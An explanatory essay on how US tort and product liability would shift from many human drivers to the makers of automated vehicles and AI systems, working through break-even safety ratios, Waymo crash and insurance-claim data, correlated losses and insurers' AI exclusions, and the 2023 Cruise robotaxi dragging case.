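# Liability law and the replacement of many people's errors by one company's machine

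## How liability works for people and for products, and the argument to be tested

Liability law determines who pays when one person's activity injures another. In the United States, most of it is tort law, under which an injured person can sue for money. State judges developed most of the rules case by case. About half of all US tort litigation concerns car accidents, as the economist Shavell noted in *Liability for Accidents* (2005). Drivers' mistakes cause most crashes, and the driver at fault or her insurer pays the damages. Automated vehicles, and AI models that do the work of doctors or lawyers, replace many separate people with one company's product. The product may make fewer mistakes than those people did, but victims can trace the remaining ones to a single company. Some legal scholars argue that this change could keep a safer machine off the road, resulting in injuries that the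 machine would have prevented.

### One crash, told twice

A driver turning left at a junction glances at her phone and hits a cyclist, who breaks a hip. The cyclist sues her for negligence, which means taking less than reasonable care. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), he must prove that she owed him a duty of care, that she breached it, that he suffered an injury of a kind the law recognises, and that her breach caused it in a reasonably direct and foreseeable way. Phone records and a witness would probably be enough. He can then collect money for his medical bills, lost pay and pain. He can collect punitive damages, an extra sum meant to punish, only if her conduct was egregious. If she was driving on company business, he may also be able to collect from her employer.

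When a driver is sued over a crash, the company that built her car has no part in the case unless something like the brakes failed, which is rare. In a federal survey of 5,471 crashes, the driver was the primary cause of 5,096 and the vehicle was the primary cause of 130 (cited in Marchant and Lindor, 2012, *The Coming Collision Between Autonomous Vehicles and the Liability System*).

The same accident could happen with a car that drives itself. The software misjudges the cyclist's speed while the owner, who has done nothing careless, is reading in the back seat. The law firm Greenberg Traurig names the manufacturer, the software developer, any fleet operator and the component suppliers as possible defendants. Marchant and Lindor expect the vehicle manufacturer to pay in most cases, partly because it has the money and partly because it is responsible for the finished product. Here, "maker"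 means the company that designs the machine and that victims would sue for its errors.

The cyclist could still allege negligence. A Brookings paper on driverless cars describes a hypothetical company that tests its automatic brakes only on dry roads and whose car then crashes in the rain. His more likely claim is product liability, the maker's or seller's liability for harm from a defective product. He must show that the defendant was in the business of selling such products and sold this one, that it was defective when it was sold, and that the defect caused his injury. He doesn't have to show that anybody was careless at the junction, but he needs evidence about the software, which usually means paying an expert.

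His position improves in one respect. *Who Is Liable in a California Driverless Vehicle Collision?* (Dolan, 2026) points out that fault still depends on the facts of the crash, but that the car's video, sensor data and telemetry may have recorded them. Since a rule change on 1 July 2026, California police can also cite the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. *Waymo Robotaxis in Los Angeles* (Sweat, 2026), an injury lawyer's guide, treats such a citation as official evidence of fault.

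### Negligence, strict liability and defects

The two main purposes of damages are to compensate victims and to give people who might injure others a reason to be careful. Shavell models the second. Let *x* be what a person spends on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident at that level of care, and *h* the harm if one happens. The best level of care, *x\**, minimizes the total *x + p(x)h*.

Under strict liability, a person pays for the harm he causes whether or not he took reasonable care. He therefore bears the total himself and chooses *x\** to keep it down. Under negligence, he pays only if his care fell short of the legal standard. If the court sets that standard at *x\**, his cheapest course is to meet it exactly. Both rules therefore lead to the same care, at least when courts get the standard right. But when an accident happens despite reasonable care, the injurer bears the loss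 under strict liability and the victim bears it under negligence.

Product liability falls somewhere between the two, depending on what is wrong with the product. US law recognises three kinds of defect.

- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design. In an example from the Brookings paper, a company accidentally ships one car with prototype braking software. The company is strictly liable, and having taken all possible care is no defence.
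- A design defect is a fault that every unit shares. Suppose a car hands control back to its driver with very little notice. An injured person will argue that it should have given notice sooner, and the maker will reply that this would have taken costly extra sensors for a trivial gain.
- A warning defect is a failure to tell people about a risk, such as the conditions in which an automated system does not work.

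The cyclist's complaint is about design, since every car running that software would have misjudged his speed. The term "strict liability" is misleading for such claims. The Congressional Research Service applies it to product liability, as have many judges, but Twerski and Henderson (2009) argue in *Manufacturers' Liability for Defective Product Designs* that courts had really been judging designs by a test of fault for decades. They found that in the great majority of states, a design claim reaches a jury only if the plaintiff offers plausible proof that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented or reduced the injury. They were defending their own rule, since they drafted the product liability volume of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, an influential summary of US law. They acknowledge that courts in a minority of states speak instead of what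 consumers expect, and a legal commentary on Mondaq reports that plaintiffs' lawyers have begun to make that argument about automated vehicles.

So a maker does not automatically pay for every crash its car causes. How much the design test protects the maker depends on whether the court compares the car with a human driver or with a slightly better version of the same car. Which comparison to use is a separate dispute.

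### Who can pay, and who should

Few drivers could pay for a serious injury out of their savings. They buy liability insurance, and the insurer pays the victim up to the policy's limit. Shavell argues that insurance changes drivers' incentive to avoid accidents but does not remove it. Insurers will charge careless customers more if they can observe how carefully customers behave, or will tend to sell partial cover if they can't, so that customers still bear some of the loss from an accident. Shavell cites estimates that the system's legal and administrative costs are a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim.

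Insurance also pays only up to a limit. Economists call a person judgment-proof if he cannot pay the full damages he owes. A driver with $30,000 of cover and no savings who does $1 million of harm leaves the victim with nearly all of the loss. He also has less reason to be careful, because the most he can lose is far below the harm he can do. A large company is rarely judgment-proof, so a plaintiff's lawyer will look for one to sue.

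That search for a solvent defendant began before cars drove themselves. In September 2026 an arbitrator held Uber liable for the negligence of one of its drivers. The driver had pulled over beside a California highway, where another vehicle struck and killed his 23-year-old passenger.

 Her parents won $40 million, according to Fortune's *Arbitrator says Uber was 'vicariously liable' for a driver’s negligence* (2026).

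Joint and several liability gives injured people more reason to sue whoever has money. Suppose a speeding driver and an automated car collide and injure a pedestrian, and a jury assigns 80% of the fault to the driver and 20% to the car's maker. Under this rule the pedestrian can collect the whole award from the maker, which must then try to recover the driver's share. Many states have restricted the rule, so its effect depends on where the crash happens.

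Apart from the company's wealth, there is also an economic reason to make it pay. A well-known principle holds that the cost of an accident should fall on the party able to avoid it most cheaply. In the example of the phone at the junction, that party is the driver. With the automated car, the owner in the back seat can do almost nothing, while the maker can correct the software in every car it has sold. Shavell (2019), in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, argues that rules based on driver fault stop reducing accidents once travellers are no longer drivers. The principle is easier to apply when either party could have prevented the accident alone than when both should have acted, as with a car that needs a human to supervise it.

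### Taking more care and doing less

Liability can reduce accidents by making people more careful, or by making them do less of whatever causes the accidents. In an invented example, driving carefully on a delivery trip costs the driver $2 in extra time and leaves a 1-in-100,000 chance of a $300,000 injury, an expected harm of $3. Careless driving takes no extra time, but the expected harm is $9. Care is worth taking because it lowers the total from $9 to $5, and the driver takes it under either rule.

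The two rules lead to different numbers of trips. Under negligence, a careful driver owes nothing for the injuries that still happen, so he makes every trip that is worth more than $2 to him. Under strict liability, each trip costs him $5 on average, so he gives up the trips worth between $2 and $5. Society is better off without those trips because they cost more than they are worth. This is Shavell's main reason for thinking that negligence allows too much of a risky activity. Similarly, when a company is strictly liable, it adds the expected cost of harm to its price, and customers buy less.

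Buying less of a product reduces harm only if customers do something safer instead. Suppose a machine causes an expected harm of $1 per trip, and the courts make its manufacturer pay for all of it. A careful human driver causes an expected harm of $3 on the same trip but, judged under negligence, pays for none of it. If other costs are equal, the machine costs $1 more per trip, so some customers will hire the driver, who is three times as dangerous. This example assumes strict liability for the manufacturer, which is harsher than the design test that Twerski and Henderson describe, so the real difference in cost could be much smaller.

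### The five premises

Drivers' mistakes are diffuse error, because many people make them independently and each is liable only for their own. Automated cars replace these with concentrated error, mistakes that all come from one design and that victims can trace to its maker. Marchant and Lindor argued in 2012 that this shift could deter companies from developing automated vehicles even if total accidents fell. Their argument depends on five premises, all of which must be true.

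1. **Responsibility passes from many users to one maker.** This would be false if courts went on blaming the people involved. They have done so before: in 1949 a US court blamed the pilot, rather than the autopilot, for a mid-air collision. Other road users can be at fault as well. When a cyclist sued the Austin company Avride after crashing into one of its delivery robots, Avride blamed the cyclist's negligence, as Axios' *Assigning blame when robots drive* (2025) reported. And where a company already pays for its human drivers' errors, less changes when a machine replaces them.

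2. **The maker pays more per accident than those users did, and gets no credit for the accidents it prevents.** The first half fails if plaintiffs seldom manage to prove a defect, or if awards against makers turn out no larger than awards against drivers. The second half fails if a good overall safety record protects a maker in court. Even if both halves hold, the maker's total bill might be modest, because there are fewer accidents to pay for. Walker Smith (2017), in *Automated Driving and Product Liability*, expects the industry to bear "a bigger slice of a smaller pie".

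3. **The price of the machine cannot absorb the difference.** If buyers saved enough on their own insurance, and noticed, they would accept a higher price and the premise would fail. Marchant and Lindor doubt that they would, since people tend to undervalue protection against future risks. Walker Smith suggests selling rides instead of cars, which would spread the cost over many small payments. An article from the Cato Institute goes further: if car makers had to pay for accidents generally, automated cars would be cheaper than ordinary ones to the extent that they crashed less. That result depends on the makers of ordinary cars paying too.

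4. **Makers therefore delay, restrict or abandon machines that are safer than people.** Marchant and Bazzi (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*, call makers' worries about liability one of the greatest obstacles to faster deployment. The Brookings paper takes the opposite view, that existing law can handle the claims without delaying anyone. The premise would be false if makers responded to liability by improving their machines and selling them anyway, or if unfinished technology was what really held them back. An affordable bill would not quite settle it, since, as Walker Smith notes, a company that cannot predict its bill may hold back or charge more just to be safe.

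5. **People suffer injuries that they would otherwise have been spared.** This fails if the machine was not in fact safer than the people it would have replaced, or if a competitor sold an equally safe one in the meantime. It also fails if the delay produced a machine so much better that it later prevented more injuries than the wait had cost. Walker Smith, who traces the same path from liability to higher prices, slower adoption and avoidable injuries, calls these scenarios "possibilities, not predictions".

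## What a maker pays compared with the people it replaces

Marchant and Lindor's 2012 argument is mainly about who gets sued. When ordinary cars collide, they write, an injured person who sues a manufacturer usually sues the maker of her own car for failing to protect her. If one of the cars was driving itself, people hurt in either car are likely to sue that car's maker, because there is no driver to blame and a crash usually means that the system failed or met conditions its programmers had not prepared it for. An expert witness who knows how the accident happened can nearly always suggest a small change that would have prevented it. Marchant and Lindor think that if enough of these lawsuits succeed, the cost could stop the development of self-driving cars.

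A car maker's liability could rise even while total liability falls, because the maker pays almost nothing today for its customers' driving. The paper does not estimate how much the maker's liability would rise. The useful comparison is between what the maker would pay and what the drivers it replaces were paying.

### The liability bill per mile

Let *a* be the number of accidents a machine has per mile, *q* the share of those accidents for which its maker ends up paying, and *s* the average payment, including the cost of lawyers and expert witnesses. The maker's liability bill per mile is

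*a × q × s*

Let the capitals *A*, *Q* and *S* stand for the same quantities when people do the driving. The maker's bill is no higher than theirs was if

*a × q × s ≤ A × Q × S*

Dividing both sides by *a × Q × S* gives

*A / a ≥ (q / Q) × (s / S)*

The left side is how many times safer the machine is than the people it replaces. The right side is the break-even safety ratio, which is how many times safer the machine must be for its maker's liability bill to be no higher than theirs was. If a maker pays for twice as large a share of its accidents as drivers do of theirs, and pays three times as much for each one, the break-even ratio is six.

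Here is an example with invented numbers.

| Per 100 million miles (invented) | People | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 400 | 80 |
| Share that lead to payment | 50% | 90% |
| Average payment | $30,000 | $150,000 |
| Total bill | $6 million | $10.8 million |
| Bill per mile | 6 cents | 10.8 cents |

The machine is five times safer than the drivers, yet its maker pays 1.8 times as much as they did. To break even, the machine would have to be (0.9 / 0.5) × (150,000 / 30,000) = 9 times safer. It would then have about 44 accidents over the same distance, and its maker would pay the same $6 million the drivers did.

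Suppose an accident does $150,000 of harm on average, whether a driver or the machine causes it. The machine then prevents 320 accidents and $48 million of harm, while its maker pays $4.8 million more than the drivers did. If that extra $4.8 million keeps the machine off the road, people suffer ten times that amount in avoidable injury and damage.

The result is sensitive to assumptions about how often the maker pays and how much. The next table varies only these two assumptions and keeps the machine five times safer than people.

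| Share of accidents paid for | Average payment | Break-even ratio | Maker's bill per mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $150,000 | 9 | 10.8 cents |
| 50% | $150,000 | 5 | 6.0 cents |
| 50% | $60,000 | 2 | 2.4 cents |
| 90% | $30,000 | 1.8 | 2.2 cents |

A maker would probably pay for fewer than the assumed nine accidents in ten. Walker Smith looked at ten years of verdicts in a legal database and found that defendants won 53% of motor vehicle cases with a product liability claim, against 35% of those that alleged negligence. Verdicts are an unusual sample, since only 3% of the roughly 4,000 motor vehicle injury cases that federal trial courts closed in 2015 reached a trial. But makers would also avoid paying for some minor injuries, because a lawyer has little reason to pay for a software expert over a sprained wrist. If win rates and awards stay as they are, Walker Smith expects plaintiffs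 to pursue mostly serious injuries, win less often, and collect somewhat more when they do win. That would lower *q* and raise *s*, so the maker's total bill could rise or fall.

### Why drivers pay so little

In the invented example, people do $60 million of harm and pay for $6 million of it. Real drivers also leave much of the harm they cause uncompensated.

Many human drivers are judgment-proof. When Walker Smith wrote in 2017, most states required only $25,000 of liability insurance for a death, and in 2012, 12.6% of motorists had no insurance at all. The median household had a net worth of about $69,000 in 2011, and the law shelters some of that from creditors. These figures are old, but updating them would hardly matter because the federal estimate he uses puts the cost of a road death to society at about $9 million, more than a hundred times that net worth. Low insurance limits reduce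 both the average payment and the number of accidents that lead to any payment, since many good claims are not worth bringing against someone who cannot pay.

Rental cars give some idea of what victims might collect from a richer defendant. Until Congress stopped them in 2005, perhaps a dozen states made rental companies pay for their customers' negligence. Industry representatives said this cost the companies more than $100 million a year, though that figure may be high because the companies were lobbying for the change. Walker Smith suggests that victims probably could not have collected that money from the drivers.

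Drivers also injure themselves. A woman who falls asleep at the wheel and hits a tree has nobody to sue, and her liability insurance pays other people, not her, so she and her health insurer bear the cost. If the car had been driving itself, she could sue its maker. In the federal survey of 5,471 crashes that Marchant and Lindor cite, 30.8% involved a single vehicle. This is only a rough guide to how many new claims makers would face. It includes some crashes that injure a passenger or a pedestrian, who can already sue the driver, and it leaves out careless drivers who hurt themselves in collisions with other cars.

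People owe nothing for accidents they cause or fail to avoid while taking reasonable care. Walker Smith gives the example of a driver who runs a stop sign and hits a car that had the right of way. If the second car's driver was careful, she owes nothing. If the second car was driving itself, its injured passengers may argue that the software should have noticed the other car was not slowing down and taken evasive action. A jury might expect this of a machine even if it would not expect it of a person. In states that keep joint and several liability, the maker might then pay the whole award, even if the jury put most of the fault on the driver who ran the sign.

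It is hard to say how common accidents are for which no driver was legally responsible. Investigators for the federal survey found that road or weather conditions were the primary cause of only 135 crashes, about 2.5%. But they were looking for the cause of each crash, not for legal negligence, and a driver can misjudge a gap in traffic without being negligent. The 2.5% also excludes the stop-sign case, since somebody there was plainly at fault. The maker's new cost comes from being a second, wealthier defendant in accidents that careless people cause.

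### Walker Smith's estimate

Walker Smith thinks makers can probably afford their larger share of a smaller total. To estimate what that share might cost, he imagines a United States in which every vehicle drives itself on every trip. He calls this "pure fantasy", but it keeps the arithmetic simple.

He starts from crash costs of $975 billion a year. About two-thirds of that is a monetary value for lost life and lost quality of life, rather than bills that anybody receives. He assumes that the industry pays 54% of the whole amount, which is far more than insurers paid at the time, because they covered 54% of the economic costs alone. Spread over 3.15 trillion miles of travel, the industry's share is about 17 cents a mile if the machines are no safer than people. The table shows his estimates as safety improves.

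| Reduction in crash costs | None | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability cost added to each new car, if makers sell cars | $30,000 | $24,000 | $15,000 | $6,000 |
| Liability cost per mile, if makers sell rides | 17 cents | 13 cents | 8 cents | 3 cents |
| Cost per mile after subtracting what drivers now spend on liability insurance | 12 cents | 9 cents | 4 cents | –1 cent |

Drivers were spending about $520 a year per vehicle on liability insurance. At today's level of safety, the industry would pay about $2,000 per vehicle, so its machines would have to be just under four times safer than people to break even. If the industry paid 54% of the economic costs and no other costs, its bill would be a third as large, and its machines would need to be only about 1.3 times safer than people.

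These ratios are far below the nine in the invented example, mainly because the example uses harsher numbers. Its accidents do 60 cents of harm a mile, about twice what Walker Smith's total implies, and its maker pays 90% of that harm, compared with the 54% he assumes. He also assumes, in the industry's favour, that legal expenses stay at 1.3% of crash costs. That may be too low, since Marchant and Lindor expect disputes over software design in most crashes, with an expert witness on at least one side. Walker Smith says the real cost could be many times higher or lower than his figures.

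If he is roughly right, the amounts are modest for a company that sells rides. Adjusted for inflation and fuel economy, petrol cost between 8 and 18 cents a mile from 1990 to 2015, and the changes had little effect on how much Americans drove. He also estimates that an Uber ride in Atlanta cost about $1.13 a mile in 2016 and that the driver received about three-quarters of it. A company that doesn't pay a driver saves about 85 cents a mile, which would cover even the 10.8 cents of liability in the invented example several times over. Taxi and delivery firms have long paid for their drivers' negligence and included the cost in their prices.

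Private cars are a harder case. In his model, the buyers of new cars pay each year for the accidents of every car already on the road, so even if the cars are twice as safe as human drivers, this adds $15,000 to the price of each new car. A buyer would get some of this back over the years through lower insurance premiums, but she would see the $15,000 first.

Walker Smith also notes that liability costs can matter even when other savings outweigh them. An automated taxi may be cheaper than a human-driven one because it needs no driver, but it would be cheaper still without liability costs, and some people who now drive themselves would switch at that lower price. Liability can therefore lead to some deaths even if the automated taxi succeeds commercially.

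### Whether buyers would pay the difference, and whether they should have to

Buyers have their own reasons to accept a higher price. In the invented example, the machine costs 4.8 cents a mile more than the drivers' insurance did and prevents 48 cents of harm. Some of that harm would have fallen on the traveller. If her share is a quarter, or 12 cents, she is better off paying the extra 4.8 cents even if she values her safety at only half its true worth. She also gains a defendant that can pay damages if the machine injures her.

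Marchant and Lindor doubt that people reason this way about future risks, and Walker Smith concedes that a buyer may look at the purchase price rather than the total cost of owning the car. A buyer also has to wait for her insurer to charge less, whereas someone who sells her car and takes robotaxis stops paying premiums at once. Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*, reports that NAMIC, an association of American insurers, wants credible data on how often automated cars cause losses, how severe those losses are, what causes them and what repairs cost. NAMIC argues that insurers cannot price automated miles differently from human ones until they have such data.

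A more basic reply is that human drivers pay too little, not that the maker pays too much. In the invented example, the maker pays for 90% of the harm its machine does and people pay for 10% of the harm they do, so neither overpays. If people paid at the maker's rate, human driving would carry a liability cost of 54 cents a mile against the machine's 10.8, and the machine would no longer look expensive. It looks expensive now because the victims of human drivers bear most of the harm themselves. Someone who holds this view will want drivers to pay more, not makers to pay less. Walker Smith has argued for a substantial increase in the liability insurance that states require, and others would charge the makers of all cars for accidents.

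The reply is strong where the unpaid harm falls on other people, as when an uninsured driver hits a cyclist. It is weaker for the driver who hits a tree, because she already bears the cost of her own broken leg, and a sensible buyer would count that cost when comparing the two cars. The reply also doesn't help a maker that has to set a price today. While people pay 6 cents and the maker pays 10.8, prices favour the more dangerous option, whichever figure is unfair. The reply does change the remedy, because if people are undercharged, cutting the maker's liability would close the price gap by leaving a second group of victims without compensation.

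### Waymo's crashes and insurance claims

The record of Waymo's driverless taxis provides numbers for part of the formula. By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. They had 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, against an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same places. That is 82% fewer, which makes the cars between five and six times safer by this measure. Crashes with a serious injury or a death were 95% fewer, or about 3 where human drivers would have had 58. Both counts include crashes that were somebody else's fault.

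For injury crashes, the ratio of the human rate to Waymo's is just under three in Los Angeles and ten in San Francisco. Waymo's rate varies much less between cities than the human rate does. It ranges from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles, while the human rate ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. With the same car, a maker with a break-even ratio of nine would pay less than the local drivers did in San Francisco and about three times as much as they did in Los Angeles.

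Waymo's human benchmark comes from police reports and mileage data for the counties where it operates. The company weights these towards the areas where its cars drive most, and it raises the injury figure because about 32% of injury crashes go unreported. The benchmark leaves out freeways, and neither it nor Waymo's own data includes much driving in snow. It covers all drivers, including drunk ones. A robotaxi often replaces a professional driver, who may be safer than average, but Waymo says no public data exist for comparing its cars with taxi or ride-hailing drivers.

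The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund, has made an independent comparison. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) took automated cars' crashes from reports that companies must file with the federal government and human drivers' crashes from state police databases. According to CBT News, the data covered 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 and 222 billion human miles. The researchers warn that the different reporting rules make the comparison difficult. To make the two sets more alike, they counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Waymo had 1.28 of these per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, Smart Cities Dive reports. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president concluded that the cars are safer than human drivers "on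 a limited scale".

The institute's ratio of three is much lower than Waymo's own five or six, but the institute also counts crashes that only damaged property. Serious crashes matter most for a liability bill. By the federal figures that Walker Smith uses, fatal crashes are less than half of 1% of all crashes but account for more than a third of the total cost. Waymo also has the least data on fatal crashes. At the national rate of about 35,000 deaths in 3.15 trillion miles, human drivers would have had only about three deaths over the distance Waymo has driven, so even a record of no deaths would not establish much. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance.

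What Waymo pays also depends on which kinds of crash remain. Human drivers would have had 72 single-vehicle injury crashes over the same distance, and Waymo had 2. In these crashes a human driver typically hurts herself and has nobody to sue, so they could have been a large source of new claims, but they have almost disappeared. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, 88 of about 180, were collisions between the front of one vehicle and the rear of another. Teoh and his colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles ran into them from behind only 40% less often. The human driver behind was therefore probably at fault in many of the 88. Unless juries start to expect automated cars to dodge such drivers, Waymo will probably pay for far fewer than nine accidents in ten.

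Insurance claims give a more direct measure. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims over 25 million driverless miles with those against human drivers. It found 92% fewer claims for bodily injury and 88% fewer for property damage. Waymo says the research also compared its cars with people driving latest-generation vehicles, a harder test because new cars tend to have better safety features.

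A claims rate combines how often accidents happen with how often somebody seeks payment for them, so it comes close to measuring *a × q*. With 92% fewer injury claims, Waymo would pay more for injuries than the drivers only if its average payment were more than 12.5 times theirs. If it paid five times as much per claim, as in the invented example, its total would be 40% of theirs. On this evidence, the second premise is right that a maker may pay more per accident, but Waymo could easily pay less in total than the people it replaces.

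The study warrants caution because it covers less than a tenth of the distance Waymo has now driven and counts claims rather than dollars. A single accident can account for most of the dollars paid. One award the size of the $40 million against Uber would add almost 15 cents a mile to what Waymo pays, even averaged over all 271 million miles it has driven.

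## Why an accident traced to one company can cost more

Two makers with the same average liability bill per mile can face very different risks. One may pay small claims steadily, while another pays almost nothing for years and then loses so much at once that it has to stop operating. Concentrating errors in one company's machine makes the second pattern more likely, and it also exposes the maker to costs that careless drivers rarely face.

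### What concentration consists of

Concentrated error requires both a shared cause and a single defendant. A taxi firm with a thousand drivers pays for all their mistakes, but the drivers make them independently. A thousand doctors who trust the same faulty textbook make the same mistake, but each has her own insurer. A fleet of self-driving cars has both a shared cause of error and a single defendant, which can raise the maker's costs in five ways.

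| Feature of concentration | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Every unit shares one design | Losses come in clusters, even if the average stays the same |
| Later plaintiffs can reuse a finding against the design | The maker pays for a larger share of accidents |
| Juries can award punitive damages | The average payment rises |
| Regulators can order recalls and suspend permits | The maker loses money outside any lawsuit |
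| The maker can pay in full | More victims sue, and they collect more |

If a company's software misreads a fire engine parked across a motorway, any car running that software is likely to make the same mistake when it meets one, though the crashes need not happen at the same moment. Some penalties also multiply with the number of cars. Federal law allows a fine of $21,000 for each vehicle that violates the main vehicle safety statute, up to $105 million for a related series of violations, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). A maker would reach that limit with 5,000 cars.

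A court's finding against a design can help everyone the design injures, whereas a finding that one driver was careless does not help somebody suing another driver. In *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore* (1979), the US Supreme Court held that federal judges may stop a defendant from disputing an issue it has already lost, even if the new plaintiff took no part in the first case. The rule favours plaintiffs because one victim's defeat cannot bind another who has not yet been to court.

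Suppose 20 people sue over the same fault, and the maker has a 20% chance of losing each case. If the cases are independent, it can expect to lose four. If its first loss decides every later case, its chance of losing case number *k* is 1 − 0.8ᵏ, and these chances add up to about 16 expected losses. That is a worst case, because the Supreme Court told judges not to let an earlier loss decide a later case where this would be unfair, for instance where the defendant had won earlier cases on the same issue, and because many product claims depend on facts that differ from crash to crash. Evidence carries over more reliably, since a second plaintiff's lawyer can start with the internal documents that the first one obtained and an expert who already knows the software.

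Punitive damages are also a bigger danger for companies than for drivers. A driver who glances at her phone has usually made a momentary mistake, and she may have no money to take. A company chooses its design deliberately, often after engineers have written down the risk and the cost of reducing it. Marchant and Bazzi write that cost-benefit calculations about safety, exaggerated safety claims and secrecy are among the things that could turn jurors against the maker of an automated car, while a comparatively low risk and compliance with standards could help it. They expect punitive awards to be larger and more frequent than in past product cases about motor vehicles.

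A company with money and a reputation may even pay for an accident it did not cause. In December 2017 a motorcyclist named Oscar Nilsson ran into a self-driving Chevrolet Bolt in San Francisco. The car, which had a human backup driver, had begun a lane change and then abandoned it. The police blamed Nilsson alone in their report. He sued General Motors, the parent company of the robotaxi developer Cruise, and GM settled for an undisclosed sum. Marchant and Bazzi think a lawyer would have been unlikely to take the case if it had not involved an automated car.

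### Why insurers prefer independent losses

Insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose 1,000 drivers each have a 1% chance of causing a $100,000 loss in a given year. Their insurer expects ten claims, costing $1 million, and will receive more than 20 in less than one year in 500. Now suppose 1,000 cars run the same program, which has a 1% chance each year of a fault that causes a $100,000 loss in every car. The expected cost is still $1 million a year, but the insurer will pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $100 million in the other.

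Most real risks lie between these extremes. Let *σ* be the standard deviation of the yearly loss on one policy, a measure of how far it typically strays from its average. Let *n* be the number of policies, and let *ρ* be the correlation between the losses on any two of them, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always happen together. The variance of the average loss per policy, which is the square of its standard deviation, is

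*σ²/n + (1 − 1/n)ρσ²*

Selling more policies shrinks the first term towards zero but barely changes the second. In the example, the expected loss per policy is $1,000 and *σ* is about $9,950. If losses are independent, the average loss over 1,000 policies has a standard deviation of about $315. If their correlation is only 0.05, the standard deviation is about $2,250, more than twice the expected loss, and selling a million more policies would hardly reduce it. The insurer then has to hold much more capital and charge for it, or refuse the risk.

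The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from some policies. An executive at Aon, an insurance broker, told the paper that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a mistake by one AI supplier that caused a thousand or ten thousand losses at once.

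Insurers can also use three standard exclusions for generative AI from ISO, a company that drafts policy wording for the industry. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes them:

- One removes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation, from a business's general liability cover.
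- A narrower one removes only personal and advertising injury.
- Another removes bodily injury and property damage from the cover for a company's products and completed work, which is the part a maker would rely on.

In July 2026, a lawyer told Jergler she had seen more insurers asking state regulators for permission to use this wording, but said it was too early to know how widely they would apply it. By November, Lucas (2026) was reporting in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that AI exclusions were spreading through general liability policies and policies that cover professional mistakes.

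The chief executive of Marsh, another large broker, warned that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty", according to Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*. Brokers earn money by arranging cover, so he has an interest in keeping exclusions narrow. But Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, also expects disputes over what the new wording excludes.

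Correlation is only part of the insurers' problem. In September 2026 the insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM described four kinds of AI loss: deepfake payment fraud, a data breach, a defective output that harms a third party, and an outage at a critical AI provider. The outage is the clearest case of many customers losing money at once. But Hinton (2026) points out in *One AI Failure, Four Policies* that the two companies did not say which type of policy would cover each kind of loss.

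The ISO wording concerns generative AI, so it may not apply to a car's driving software. It matters more for chatbots, where it could concentrate liability further. If an accountant's policy no longer covers mistakes she copied from a chatbot, a client who loses money has less to gain by suing her and more reason to pursue the chatbot's maker. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, wants the government to help build a market for AI insurance because he thinks cover could speed up adoption.

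### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a street in San Francisco against the signal when a person driving a Nissan hit her. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi with no human driver. The robotaxi braked but ran over her before it stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet at up to about 7 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

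The driver of the Nissan caused the first impact and fled, but the dragging was the robotaxi's error. Exponent, an engineering firm that examined the crash for Cruise's lawyers, concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and not driven on without checking.

Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next morning. In meetings with regulators and city officials that day, they tried to play the full video, but a poor internet connection interrupted it in several meetings, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise also left the dragging out of its statements to journalists. It later commissioned a review from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. The firm did not find that employees had set out to deceive anyone.

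California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had learned about the dragging from another government agency and had received the full video on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars.

| Consequence for Cruise | Response to |
|---|---|
| Settlement with the injured woman, reportedly $8 million to $12 million | The crash |
| Recall of 950 cars to change their software | The crash |
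| $1.5 million penalty from the federal road safety regulator | The disclosure |
| $500,000 criminal fine for a false report to that regulator | The disclosure |
| $112,500 penalty from California's utilities commission | The disclosure |
| Suspension of its driverless permits in California | Both |

The penalties for inadequate disclosure total about $2.1 million, perhaps a fifth of what the woman received. The suspension did far more damage than any of these payments, but it is hard to say how much of it was for the crash. The department said both that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. It acted three weeks after the crash, once it had the full video, so the inadequate disclosure probably mattered a great deal. But the missing part of the video also showed the most dangerous thing the car did, so Cruise might have lost its permits even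 if it had described the dragging on the first day.

Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide two days after the suspension. Its chief executive resigned in November, and in December it dismissed nine senior managers and cut about 900 jobs, roughly a quarter of its staff. General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise by December 2024, when it stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

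The driver of the Nissan was still at large months later and had paid nothing. The law isn't lenient towards hit-and-run drivers, but someone has to find them first. A robotaxi records its own crashes and belongs to a company that is easy to find. The injured woman therefore got her money from Cruise, though a human driver had hit her first.

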